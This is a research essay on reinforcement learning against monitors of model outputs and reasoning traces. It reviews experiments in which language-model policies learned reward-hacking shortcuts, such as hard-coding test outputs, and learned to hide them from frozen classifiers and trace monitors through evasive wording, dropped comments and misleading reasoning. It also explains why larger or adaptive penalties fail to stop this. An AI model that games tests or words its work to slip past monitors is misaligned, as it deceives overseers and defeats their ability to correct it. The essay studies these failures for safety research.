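Training can find even much rarer texts if intermediate changes raise the reward. Suppose that the monitor misses a shortcut only when its trace differs from the usual wording in three ways, and that each difference occurs independently in one shortcut out of 200. All three occur together in one shortcut out of 8 million. But if the first difference alone lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.65, it raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.35, which is already more than the 0.28 for honest work. Training can then make the first difference common,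 after which only the second and third have to occur by chance. If the score stays at 0.95 until all three differences are present, having one or two of them earns no extra reward, and training is very unlikely to find the combination.

So a finely graded score gives the policy more to learn from when it improves its wording, as well as when it improves its behaviour. The five premises don't settle how much of the space between ordinary wording and wording the monitor misses has a score that improves gradually, so experiments would have to measure it.

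### What a fixed monitor adds

Any monitor makes mistakes, including one that its developers update every day, but a frozen monitor's mistakes stay in place for as long as training lasts, so the model has more time to learn to exploit them. In the example at β = 0.1, the ratio of rare wording to honest work has to grow about 1,100-fold to reach the optimum. If each training update raised that ratio by 5%, this would take about 143 updates. If someone corrected the error after 50 updates, the rare wording would have reached only about 1.3% of outputs.

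Developers could instead keep the monitor fixed and stop early. The example supports this up to a point, because the policy at β = 0.2 is better than the one they started with. But developers who watched only the monitor score, without behaviour labels, would not know to stop there. As β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the average score keeps improving, from 0.050 to 0.025 to 0.020, while honest work falls from 93% of outputs to 0.1%.

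### Earlier evidence from preference rewards

Researchers first measured this rise and fall in a different setting, where a reward model stands in for human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by treating the judgements of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model, which the policy never trained on.

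At first both rewards rose. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the proxy reward went on rising while the gold reward levelled off and then fell. They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most, the curve was

gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

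gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. In the first formula the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). They had fitted it to data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what would happen with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold rewards.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty β let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but brought no measurable gain in gold reward at that divergence. In effect, the larger penalty acted like early stopping, though they cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. In the three-output example, a larger β also helps only by keeping the policy closer to π0.

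Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which simple noise in the proxy cannot explain. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for high noise. The gold reward then rises less than the proxy suggests, but it keeps rising. So either the errors had a different distribution, or optimisation was finding places where the proxy was systematically wrong.

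They could not say exactly how the amount of training data affected the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since supplied a formula. Under their assumptions, no policy can gain more true reward over the starting policy than

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers. K is the divergence budget, the largest average KL divergence from the starting policy that training allows. M is the number of comparisons in the data, each recording which of two answers someone preferred. p is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for the current prompt, so it roughly measures how far the data on some prompts help with others.

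The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, so the gain is at most the smaller of them. The starting policy picks answers without knowing their rewards, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality, moving a distribution by a divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the t that minimises this gives a bound of σ√(2K). The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. On average, no more than 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, and the highest of that many normally distributed rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

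With p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the data support a gain of at most 3.26σ, and divergence beyond about 5.3 does not raise that limit. Doubling the data raises it by 6%, and ten times as much data raises it by 20%. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not by itself imply that the true reward will fall once the policy passes that divergence. Aouad and colleagues also constructed cases that come within a constant factor of the bound, and both results hold when the comparisons are noisy.

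The test of the predicted growth used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. One fixed model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and these were paired to give 300,000 comparisons. The formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fit better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data. It held for best-of-n sampling and for reweighting the starting policy's outputs by proxy reward.

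### What carries over to monitors

The experimental design carries over almost unchanged, with behaviour labels replacing the gold model and the monitor replacing the proxy. The sign to look for is a monitor score that keeps improving after the behaviour has started to get worse. The slow return on data probably carries over too, at least in outline. If each labelled example helps the monitor only with similar texts, developers should expect a tenfold increase in labels to allow modestly more optimisation.

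The forms of the curves are less likely to carry over. A preference reward has no natural upper limit, and in the theory a better answer can always turn up. But a shortcut either happened or didn't, and the shortcut rate can't fall below zero. Aouad and colleagues also assume that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A monitor, however, generalises from the texts it has seen, so one new label might correct its errors on many related wordings, and one mistake might leave many related wordings open to exploitation.

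The pressure on the policy also comes from a different source. In the preference experiments, the proxy was the entire reward, so only the proxy's errors pushed the policy towards bad answers. A monitor score is only one term in R − λψ. The task term rewards the shortcut whatever the monitor does, so training favours texts where the monitor scores the shortcut too low. The reassuring result for pure noise therefore does not apply. Even if the monitor's errors were random, the shortcuts it happened to score low would receive more reward than honest work on tasks where honest work fails.

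Policy size may also matter more for monitors than for reward models. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against reward models and found that the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. But in OpenAI's March tests, larger open models were somewhat better at controlling their traces, and a policy with more control has more ways to separate what it does from what it writes.

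The greatest difference is in the divergence budget. Gao and colleagues noted that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little divergence, and evasive wording is a change of that kind. With the same three outputs, suppose a policy keeps honest work at 90% and takes a shortcut 10% of the time, as before, but always in the rare wording. Its divergence from π0 is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. With the numbers used above, the preference formula would allow more than ten times that divergence, far more than this policy needs to hide all its shortcuts from the monitor.

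## Experiments in which models were trained against a text monitor

Experiments show that training can exploit a monitor's errors, as OpenAI first reported in 2025. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning traces can produce traces containing bad behaviour that the monitor cannot detect.

A later experiment by Jiang and colleagues is the cleanest test of a frozen text classifier. Their classifier reads the words in finished programs, including the comments, but not reasoning. The experiment therefore tests the argument about fixed classifiers in general, and other experiments are needed to show how much of the result holds for reasoning traces.

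### A classifier that counts words

The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It received competitive-programming problems, each with a file of visible tests that it could read but not change. It had up to three turns to submit a program, and after a failed turn it saw the first test the program had failed and the expected output. Each training step used eight attempts at one problem from a set of 200.

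The prompt permitted shortcuts by telling the model that any program passing the visible tests counted as a success, even one that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs. An earlier prompt had said only that the tests were read-only, and it produced no shortcuts in 160 attempts. With the permissive prompt and no monitor penalty, 85% of the passing solutions to held-out problems were shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows whether a monitor stays accurate on a policy that has learned to cheat, but not how often models cheat without permission.

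GPT-5.4 labelled the behaviour of more than 60,000 distinct passing solutions. For each one, it received the problem, the visible tests, the program and the program's output on six hidden tests, but not the monitor's score. A rule based on outputs alone would have done worse. On a sample of 319 solutions, such a rule flagged 119, and the judge confirmed only 82 of those. The other 37 were honest programs that timed out, crashed or had a bug that made them print a constant. In a separate check on 305 attempts from the study's larger dataset, a human annotator agreed with the final labels 97% of the time.

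The monitor used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way of turning a text into numbers. It records how often the text uses each word, or each pair of neighbouring words, and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. In a common version, the value for word j is

x_j = (1 + log(count of j)) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing j)

and it is zero if the word doesn't occur. The classifier multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1:

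ψ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Jiang and colleagues fitted the weights on 133,009 labelled attempts and then froze them. On new problems with read-only tests, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.967, or 0.982 when they counted only programs that passed.

However, at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest passing programs, the classifier missed about 6% of passing shortcuts. At a looser threshold that flagged 5% of honest programs, it still missed about 5% of the shortcuts, so these looked like honest code to the classifier. In the same data, 93% of shortcut programs contained a comment that named the shortcut. The classifier probably relied on those comments and missed mainly the programs that lacked them.

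About 22% of attempts under this prompt were shortcuts, so a shortcut program without a telltale comment would turn up roughly once in 65 attempts, or once every eight training steps. There were therefore many opportunities for training to reinforce one.

### The return of shortcuts after step 120

Jiang and colleagues set λ to 10, so a monitor score of 0.1 cancels the whole reward for passing the tests. During the first 120 steps, shortcuts made up 4.7% of passing solutions to held-out problems, compared with 85% without a penalty. Over the same period, the classifier got worse at recognising the policy's shortcuts. Its AUC on passing training solutions started at 0.96 and averaged 0.68 between steps 61 and 120. A developer who stopped training at step 120 and looked only at the shortcut rate would have concluded that the monitor worked.

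When eight of the runs were continued to step 240, the shortcuts came back. Between steps 121 and 240, 46% of passing training solutions were shortcuts, and the AUC fell to 0.14. Of 344 shortcuts from those steps, 339 scored below 0.5, and most no longer contained comments. A detector that reads the model's internal states and was not used in this training flagged 96% of them.

That detector doesn't read text, so it shows that the programs were recognisable as shortcuts, but not that their text revealed this. A simpler classifier, which looks at features of the program such as whether the visible tests' inputs and outputs appear in it, flagged 89% of the same 344 shortcuts. The text that the monitor read still contained the evidence, which was worded evasively rather than left out.

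Drift, meaning change that would have happened without pressure from the monitor, is unlikely to explain most of the disappearance of the comments. In a sample of 963 shortcuts from nine versions of the training set-up, about three-quarters still contained words that refer to tests, examples or hard-coding, so training in this environment does not routinely remove such words. Scoring the shortcuts from the unpenalised runs with the same TF-IDF classifier would be a more direct test.

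The results also differed greatly between runs. Most of the shortcuts came from a few random seeds, and the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.14 runs from 0.08 to 0.78. The interval comes from repeatedly drawing a random set of runs and recomputing the AUC, which changes drastically when the draw leaves out the few runs with most of the shortcuts. The 344 shortcuts are therefore much weaker evidence than 344 independent cases would be.

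The shortcut rates are uncertain for the same reason. For held-out problems, the paper gives 13–14% in one place and 19.8% in another, the latter with an interval from 0.5% to 47.6%. The 46% for training problems can't be a simple share of the judged solutions, because there were 344 shortcuts and 1,233 honest solutions, which makes the share 22%. It may be an average over runs, which would give a run with few passing solutions as much weight as a run with many.

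Despite these uncertainties, the experiment shows that a policy can quickly learn to evade a frozen text classifier. Each run had sampled only 1,920 attempts by step 240. It is much less clear how often this would happen in new runs. The evaded monitor may still have been better than none, since the highest average shortcut rate was 46%, well below the 85% that the policy reached without a penalty in its first 120 steps.

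### Which features survived

Jiang and colleagues also trained policies against two other frozen classifiers that read the finished files. One uses seven features of the program, mostly about whether values from the visible tests appear in it literally. The other uses 22 features, the same seven plus 15 that describe changes to the test file. The policy cannot change the test file in this setup, so the 15 extra features never vary, and any difference in the larger classifier's scores comes from the original seven.

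| Monitor used as the penalty | AUC before training | Steps | Shortcuts among passing solutions (95% interval) | Honest passes per attempt | On-policy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.982 | 20–120 | 4.7% (2.9–6.8) | 29.0% | 0.68 |
| TF-IDF | | 140–240 | 19.8% (0.5–47.6) | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| 22 features | 0.986 | 20–120 | 2.5% (1.5–3.5) | 34.8% | 1.00 |
| 22 features | | 140–240 | 1.2% (0.3–2.3) | 33.3% | 0.98 |
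| 7 features | 0.983 | 20–120 | 10.5% (2.3–24.7) | 30.2% | 0.98 |
| 7 features | | 140–240 | 4.7% (0.5–12.3) | 32.4% | 0.99 |

The shortcut and honest-pass rates are for held-out problems. Both AUC columns cover only solutions that passed the visible tests, and the on-policy figures come from training problems at steps 61–120 and 121–240.

Before training, the three monitors were almost equally accurate. The 22-feature detector was clearly worse than TF-IDF by one measure: at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest outputs, it missed 12% of passing shortcuts. Yet the policy did not evade it within 240 steps. Accuracy before training therefore didn't predict which monitor would resist evasion.

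A better guide is what the policy must give up to lower its score. A program runs the same with or without its comments, so changing them doesn't reduce the task reward. Partial changes also lower a TF-IDF monitor's score, because each word contributes separately to the sum. If the sum for a shortcut is 3, the score is 0.95. Rewording that lowers the sum to 2 lowers the score to 0.88. With λ = 10, that raises the reward by about 0.7, which is most of what the policy earns for passing the tests.

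The expected outputs are different, because a hard-coded program needs them to pass. If the policy removes one, the program fails that test and the policy loses the reward, unless the program computes the answer some other way. So a monitor is probably harder to evade when it relies on features that the shortcut needs to work. Some shortcuts may avoid these features too, but the policy found none in the 1,920 attempts of each run.

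The seven-feature detector failed in another way. In the first 120 steps, 10.5% of passing solutions were shortcuts, while the detector's AUC stayed at 0.98. The detector still ranked shortcuts above honest solutions, so the policy had not fooled it, but the penalty did not stop the policy from taking some shortcuts.

One possible reason is that this AUC covers only solutions that pass, whereas in training a shortcut also competes with attempts that fail. With λ = 10, a passing shortcut earns more than a failed attempt unless its monitor score is at least 0.1 higher. This is more likely if the monitor also gives honest code fairly high scores, as the seven-feature detector seems to do. It gave honest passing solutions from the TF-IDF runs an average score of 0.34, compared with 0.14 from the 22-feature detector. The two detectors weight the seven shared features differently because the larger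 one could use its other features to account for the edited tests in its training data. The difference in shortcut rates may also be due to chance, since the intervals overlap and the seven-feature detector's rate fell to 4.7% with longer training.

### From comments to reasoning traces

Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a reasoning trace may help the model reach its answer. A shortcut that takes a lot of working out should therefore be harder to carry out without written reasoning, whereas a model can omit the reasoning for an easy shortcut as readily as it can omit a comment. Most experiments on traces use easy shortcuts, which makes evasion more likely than it would be on demanding tasks.

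Until recently, the evidence for evasion of trace monitors came only from closed systems inside companies. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces it with open models in two environments. One consists of basic Python problems that have honest solutions, and in the other the model can earn reward only by cheating. In both, policies trained on a joint task and monitor reward learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. (Probes of the models' internal states still detected most of the shortcuts.)

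The result on Python problems matters because a shortcut has no advantage where the policy can reliably solve the task. Having an honest solution available is evidently not enough to prevent shortcuts. On similar problems, Zhou and Tao found that around half of the outputs failed the visible test even in the runs with the fewest shortcuts. A hard-coded answer nearly always passes, so it still earns more task reward on average.

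By the end of one of their runs, all 128 sampled traces opened with the same sentence. The run produced 120 shortcuts, 119 of which hard-coded the visible test, yet the median monitor score was zero. To measure how early the model settled on its answer, they cut the trace short and asked the model for an answer. It settled on the shortcut only after the last point the monitor checked, although the shortcut was still visible in the finished code.

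The repeated opening doesn't explain the low score by itself. Two runs with a different monitor, whose score barely varied, also developed repeated openings. When Zhou and Tao applied the early-commitment measure to those runs, the median was 1.0, the same as without a monitor. Stock phrases in a trace are therefore not good evidence of evasion unless the behaviour and the score also indicate evasion.

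It is also not always clear what the policy was doing. In another run under the same penalty, 123 of 128 traces opened in the same general way. But 86 of the 113 outputs labelled as shortcuts did not hard-code the visible test, and Zhou and Tao did not establish what they did instead. In that run, the label means only that a program passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test, so some of these programs may simply have been wrong.

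### Transfer to tasks without a penalty

A policy that learns to hide shortcuts on some tasks may also hide them on others. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues, in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, tested this on the LessWrong forum's usual kind of small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four types of multiple-choice question, each with extra information that pointed to a bad answer:

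- false scores from a grader
- the user's own opinion
- a few leaked test cases that a faulty program passes
- a benefit to the user from choosing the unethical option

The system prompt told the model to ignore this information, but training rewarded the answer that the information favoured. Choosing that answer was labelled a shortcut, regardless of what the model wrote. Each run trained on three of the four types, along with 800 ordinary questions, and kept the fourth for testing. In a further test, which no run trained on, users stated false and dangerous medical beliefs.

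Another language model acted as the overseer and penalised text that revealed the shortcut. In some runs it penalised the reasoning trace. In others it penalised only the summary that the trained model writes after the trace, and applied a stricter standard.

When the overseer penalised the trace, the models took the shortcut nearly every time on the training tasks, and the trace monitor flagged almost none of these cases. The models also took shortcuts on the held-out type of question and the medical questions, and the monitor still caught almost none of them, even though nobody had penalised the models' reasoning on those tasks.

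Penalising only the summary had a similar effect on the traces, including those for held-out tasks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers two explanations. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. Because the answer depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both.

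The published graphs for the smaller model show the clearest examples from four runs, so they demonstrate that transfer can happen but give little indication of its typical size. In another test, Mitrani and colleagues removed the special formatting that had marked the extra information during training and put the information into ordinary prose. With Qwen3-8B, the hiding still transferred when the held-out task involved leaked test cases or false scores. It did not transfer when the task involved the user's opinion, and the results for the unethical option diverged. This suggests that the models had learned more than a response to the formatting, although the hiding transferred inconsistently.

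These detection rates don't distinguish traces that left out the extra information from traces that were worded evasively. Some traces never mentioned the information and read like normal work on the question. Others gave a misleading account of how the model reached its answer, or contained text that had little to do with the question. A stronger monitor might find evidence in the misleading or unrelated text, but perhaps not in the traces that read like normal work.

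The task reward may also partly explain why the models did not mention the extra information. Once a model has learned always to choose the answer this information favours, it no longer needs to discuss it. Comparing the two kinds of run cannot isolate this effect, because every run penalised either the trace or the summary, and the reward also depended on the length of both. A run with neither penalty would isolate it.

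Mitrani and colleagues note that the shortcuts in their experiments require no reasoning. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so hiding its reasoning doesn't make the shortcut harder to take. It is an open question whether a model that learned to hide its reasoning on these tasks would also hide it on tasks where the misbehaviour requires a long reasoning trace.

### Silent shortcuts in a run at Google

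A small Google training run that was not part of any production model suggests that pressure on traces can have a similar effect in a developer's own systems. During the run, silent shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes measurements from the run, and Cheng quotes the relevant passage.

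The solutions suggest that behaviour did not improve, although someone who read only the traces could mistake the fall in hacking-related words for an improvement. At the end of training, the traces still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so the policy had not learned to hide all of them.

These figures count different things, so multiplying them would not give a rate of hidden shortcuts. The 26% refers to features that tend to accompany shortcuts but may also appear in honest solutions. The 61% refers to hacking-related words, and one trace can contain many of them. The share of shortcuts that the traces mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of only 28%. Much of the larger fall in hacking-related words therefore probably came from traces that still mentioned the shortcut but used fewer such words, or from traces without a shortcut.

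This also makes it hard to tell whether a trace left out the shortcut or described it evasively. If Google searched for particular words, it would have counted a trace that described the shortcut in other words as not mentioning it. A reader who judged the meaning of each trace could find a smaller rise in omissions. If Google already judged the traces by meaning, the rise is in traces that do leave out the shortcut, and a better monitor of the same traces would not help much with those cases.

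Google's comparison run, in which the training process no longer had access to the traces, makes it unlikely that the task reward alone explains the decline in mentions. However, there was only one run of each kind, so how much the result would vary between random seeds is unknown.

A KL penalty may also cause silence. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding one led models to take shortcuts while their traces described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. At the exact optimum, a KL penalty would not make silence more common among equally rewarded shortcuts than it was in π0. So the starting models' shortcuts may already have been mostly silent, or the runs may have ended far from the optimum. If Google's two runs used the same KL penalty, it can't easily explain a decline that occurred in only one.

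## Why a larger penalty does not repair the monitor

A larger penalty discourages shortcuts as long as the monitor gives them higher scores than honest work. It has no effect on shortcuts that score the same as honest work, and it encourages shortcuts that score lower. The policy learned to evade the word-frequency classifier even with a penalty weight of 10.

### When a penalty deters a shortcut

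The formula for the optimum already implies that a shortcut s ends up less common than honest work h if r_s − r_h is smaller than β · ln( π0(h) / π0(s) ). Substituting r = R − λψ and rearranging gives

λ(ψ_s − ψ_h) > (R_s − R_h) + β · ln( π0(s) / π0(h) )

The left side is the extra penalty on the shortcut, and the right side is its extra task reward, adjusted for how common it was before training. If the shortcut started out rarer than honest work, the logarithm is negative, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. The penalty weight λ multiplies only the difference between the monitor's scores for the shortcut and honest work, so if those scores are equal, the left side is zero for any λ.

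In the three-output example with β = 0.1, the right side is about 0.48 for the plainly worded shortcut. Its score is 0.93 higher than that of honest work, so any λ above 0.52 makes it the less common of the two. For the rare wording the right side is only 0.02, but the difference in score is zero, so no λ is large enough. The table shows how common the rare wording becomes if only λ and its own score change:

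| λ | Rare wording scores 0.10 | Rare wording scores 0.02, like honest work | Rare wording scores 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 36% | 37% |
| 1 | 35% | 55% | 57% |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 55% | 77% |

In the middle column, raising λ from 1 to 10 changes almost nothing. In the first column, a difference of 0.08, too small to matter at most thresholds, is enough for λ = 10 to remove the rare wording almost completely. (The share first rises there, because the penalty removes the plain shortcut before it removes the rare one.)

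The last column shows the dangerous case, in which the monitor scores a shortcut slightly lower than honest work, so the shortcut gains from every increase in λ. The word-frequency classifier ended up in roughly this position, with an on-policy AUC of 0.14.

A larger λ also raises the reward for finding the monitor's errors. Switching from the plain shortcut to the rare wording increases the reward by 0.93 at λ = 1 and by 9.3 at λ = 10. Wong and colleagues report the same tendency in their coding experiments. Frequent or heavy penalties dominated the reward, which suppressed shortcuts but encouraged evasion.

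The same experiments show that a larger penalty can make up for random errors. Wong and colleagues simulated weak monitors by randomly flipping some of the true behaviour labels, so no wording reliably escaped detection. If such a monitor is right with probability a, it flags a shortcut with probability a and honest work with probability 1 − a. The average difference in score between the two is therefore 2a − 1, which is 0.8 for a monitor with 90% accuracy and 0.4 for one with 70%. Doubling λ makes up for the weaker monitor, and the policy can't shrink the difference by rewording its output.

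In training, these simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for a shortcut and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though only about 35% of honest attempts succeeded.

### Letting the monitor score set the penalty

Developers don't know in advance how far apart the scores will be, so they may prefer to adjust λ during training. The standard method comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward while keeping the average of some cost below a limit. With the monitor score as the cost and d as the limit, the problem is to maximise the average of R subject to

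average ψ ≤ d

The method combines the two into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average R − λ(average ψ − d)

The policy is updated to raise L and λ is updated to lower it. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(average ψ − d), so a step of size η that lowers L is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average ψ − d))

This is dual ascent, which raises the penalty weight while the average score is above the target and lowers it while the score is below. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that such methods converge under a Slater-type condition, which roughly means that some policy can meet the limit with some margin.

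The update is flawed because its only information about behaviour is the monitor score. Suppose the target in the three-output example is 0.05. If the policy could write only honest work and the plain shortcut, λ would settle at about 0.88 and 3% of outputs would be shortcuts. When the rare wording is also available, the evasive outputs pull the average score down, so the update relaxes the penalty and λ settles at about 0.80. The average score is exactly on target in both cases, but the share of shortcuts rises to 56%.

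Zhou and Tao's results suggest that this could happen in practice. Three of their runs would have met a target of 0.02, but two of those had shortcuts in about nine out of ten outputs.

A limit on the average also leaves room for some plain shortcuts. In the example, each one scores 0.90 above the target, and 30 outputs that score 0.02 are enough to offset it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of pitfall "safety compensation". Evasive shortcuts also score 0.02, so they help offset the plain ones.

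Starting λ at zero and raising it gradually may even make evasion easier to find. Without a penalty, the optimal share of the rare wording in the example is 1%, ten times its share in π0, because training makes both shortcuts more likely. If the policy reaches that share before the penalty takes effect, later steps will sample the rare wording about ten times as often as the first steps did.

A more responsive update doesn't solve the problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that dual ascent is what engineers call integral control. It adds up past violations, so it reacts late, overshoots and often oscillates. They add two terms:

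λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, average cost minus limit, and I is its running total, which cannot go below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are constants. In simulated robot tasks, the extra terms damped the oscillations and reduced violations. But when a policy learns to evade a monitor, the monitor's average score falls. Once the score is below the limit, Δ is negative, I shrinks, and ∂ is zero while the score keeps falling, so none of the three terms pushes λ up.

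### What the guarantees assume about the cost

Constrained reinforcement learning comes with convergence proofs, but any assurance they add over choosing λ by hand depends on their assumptions. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that their version of the method almost surely reaches a policy that satisfies its constraint. They assume that values are bounded, that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, and that every local minimum of the cost that guides training satisfies the constraint. The last assumption means that a policy can't get stuck above the limit.

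The proof takes the cost as given. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, the cost is a simulated Mars rover crashing into a rock, or the torque a robot applies to its joints. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, it is contact with a hazard. The simulator measures these directly, so a robot can't apply high torque while the simulator records low torque. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) predicts the cost from a rule written in ordinary language, and contrasts this with existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which need the true cost.

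When the cost is reliable, adjusting λ automatically has clear advantages over fixing it. One robot that Tessler and colleagues simulated, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, had a torque limit of 25%. With λ fixed at 0.00001, it used 40.8%. With λ fixed at 0.1, it used 13.9% but earned almost no reward. The adaptive method reached 26.7%, slightly above the limit, and kept about half the reward the robot earned without a penalty.

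If a developer replaces the torque with a monitor score, the mathematics can still hold, but the conclusion is only that the average score is at most d. A policy that always uses the rare wording meets this limit. Evasion even makes the assumptions easier to satisfy, because it gives the policy another way to get below the limit.

The constraint can be turned into a limit on shortcuts if one more quantity is known. If p is the shortcut rate and m₁ the average score of shortcuts, then p·m₁ can't exceed the average score, so

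p ≤ d / m₁

With d = 0.05, shortcuts with an average monitor score of 0.8 can make up at most 6% of outputs. If their average score falls to 0.26, the limit rises to 19%, and at 0.05 or below there is no limit. So the guarantee depends on how high the monitor scores the shortcuts that the policy takes at the end of training.

The closest precedent for a learned cost is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. It adjusted the penalty weight λ according to a moving average of the cost model's output, and also tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more made the model harmless at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less made it helpful at the expense of harmlessness. Even the moderate weights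 of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive λ.

Human raters, whose judgments didn't depend on the cost model, found 53% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after three rounds of training with this method. But before each round, Dai and colleagues collected new answers, had people label them, and trained the cost model again. From the second round on, they also added prompts designed to expose weaknesses. The cost model classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. These results support combining an adaptive λ with fresh human labels, but they provide little evidence about how an adaptive λ would perform with a monitor that nobody updates.

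Later work has tried to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and provides probabilistic guarantees. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. Neither approach helps if the constraint uses scores that the policy has learned to keep low.

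Developers could instead set λ from behaviour labels on a sample of outputs. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses costs that equal 1 if an output breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the limit is the share of outputs allowed to break it. With accurate labels, this method would raise λ when the model evaded the monitor, but raising λ does not help if the penalty is still λψ. In the example, no λ brings the shortcut rate below about 55%, so with a target of 5%, λ would rise forever. Unless developers had set a maximum for λ and forgotten about it, they could at least tell from this rise that the monitor had stopped working.

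### Where a larger penalty worked

In Jiang and colleagues' main experiments, a larger penalty achieved most of what a developer would want. The monitor was a detector that read the model's internal states while the model wrote code. The model trained either on problems that all had correct tests or on a mixed set that also included versions whose tests expected a wrong result, so only a shortcut could pass them. The evaluation problems were all new and had correct tests.

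| Training problems | λ | Shortcuts among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| Mixed | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Mixed | 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| Correct tests only | 0 | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| Correct tests only | 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| Correct tests only | 10 | 4.7% | 28.7% |

These are averages over steps 20 to 120. A newer version of the detector, fitted on more complete labels, gave 3.0% at λ = 2 and 1.5% or less at λ = 10. In a shorter set of experiments with a 14-billion-parameter policy, a penalty with λ = 10 cut the share of shortcuts from 96% to 4%.

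A penalty of 0.5 had almost no effect, and raising the penalty from 2 to 10 made little difference. The deterrence condition predicts roughly this if the monitor keeps scoring shortcuts higher. If λ is too small, the shortcut remains the better choice, and once λ is large enough, increasing it further helps little.

The scores that Jiang and colleagues report for the mixed set allow a rough check. At λ = 0.5, passing shortcuts scored 0.88 on average, honest passes 0.02 and failed attempts 0.16. A passing shortcut therefore kept a reward of 0.56, less than the 0.99 for an honest pass but far more than the −0.08 for a failure. Since honest attempts often fail, what matters is their average reward. If a fraction q of them pass, and the KL term is ignored, honest attempts do better than a passing shortcut when

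q > (1 − λψ_s + λψ_f) / (1 − λψ_h + λψ_f)

where ψ_f is the average score of failed attempts. The next table applies this to the detector and to a second monitor, a self-report probe. The probe adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and classifies the model's internal states at that point.

| λ | Monitor | Pass rate that honest attempts need | Shortcuts among passing solutions, later in training |
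|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Detector | 60% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | Self-report probe | 70% | 40.9% |
| 1 | Detector | 15% | 0.0% |
| 1 | Self-report probe | 43% | 50.9% |

The last column covers steps 140 to 240 for λ = 0.5 and steps 260 to 360 for λ = 1. Honest passes never made up much more than 30% of attempts in these experiments. The detector at λ = 1 is the only setting where honest work needed less than that, and the only one where shortcuts disappeared. Shortcuts still made up 7% of passing solutions at step 120 and did not disappear until later, perhaps because no honest attempt could pass the problems with wrong tests.

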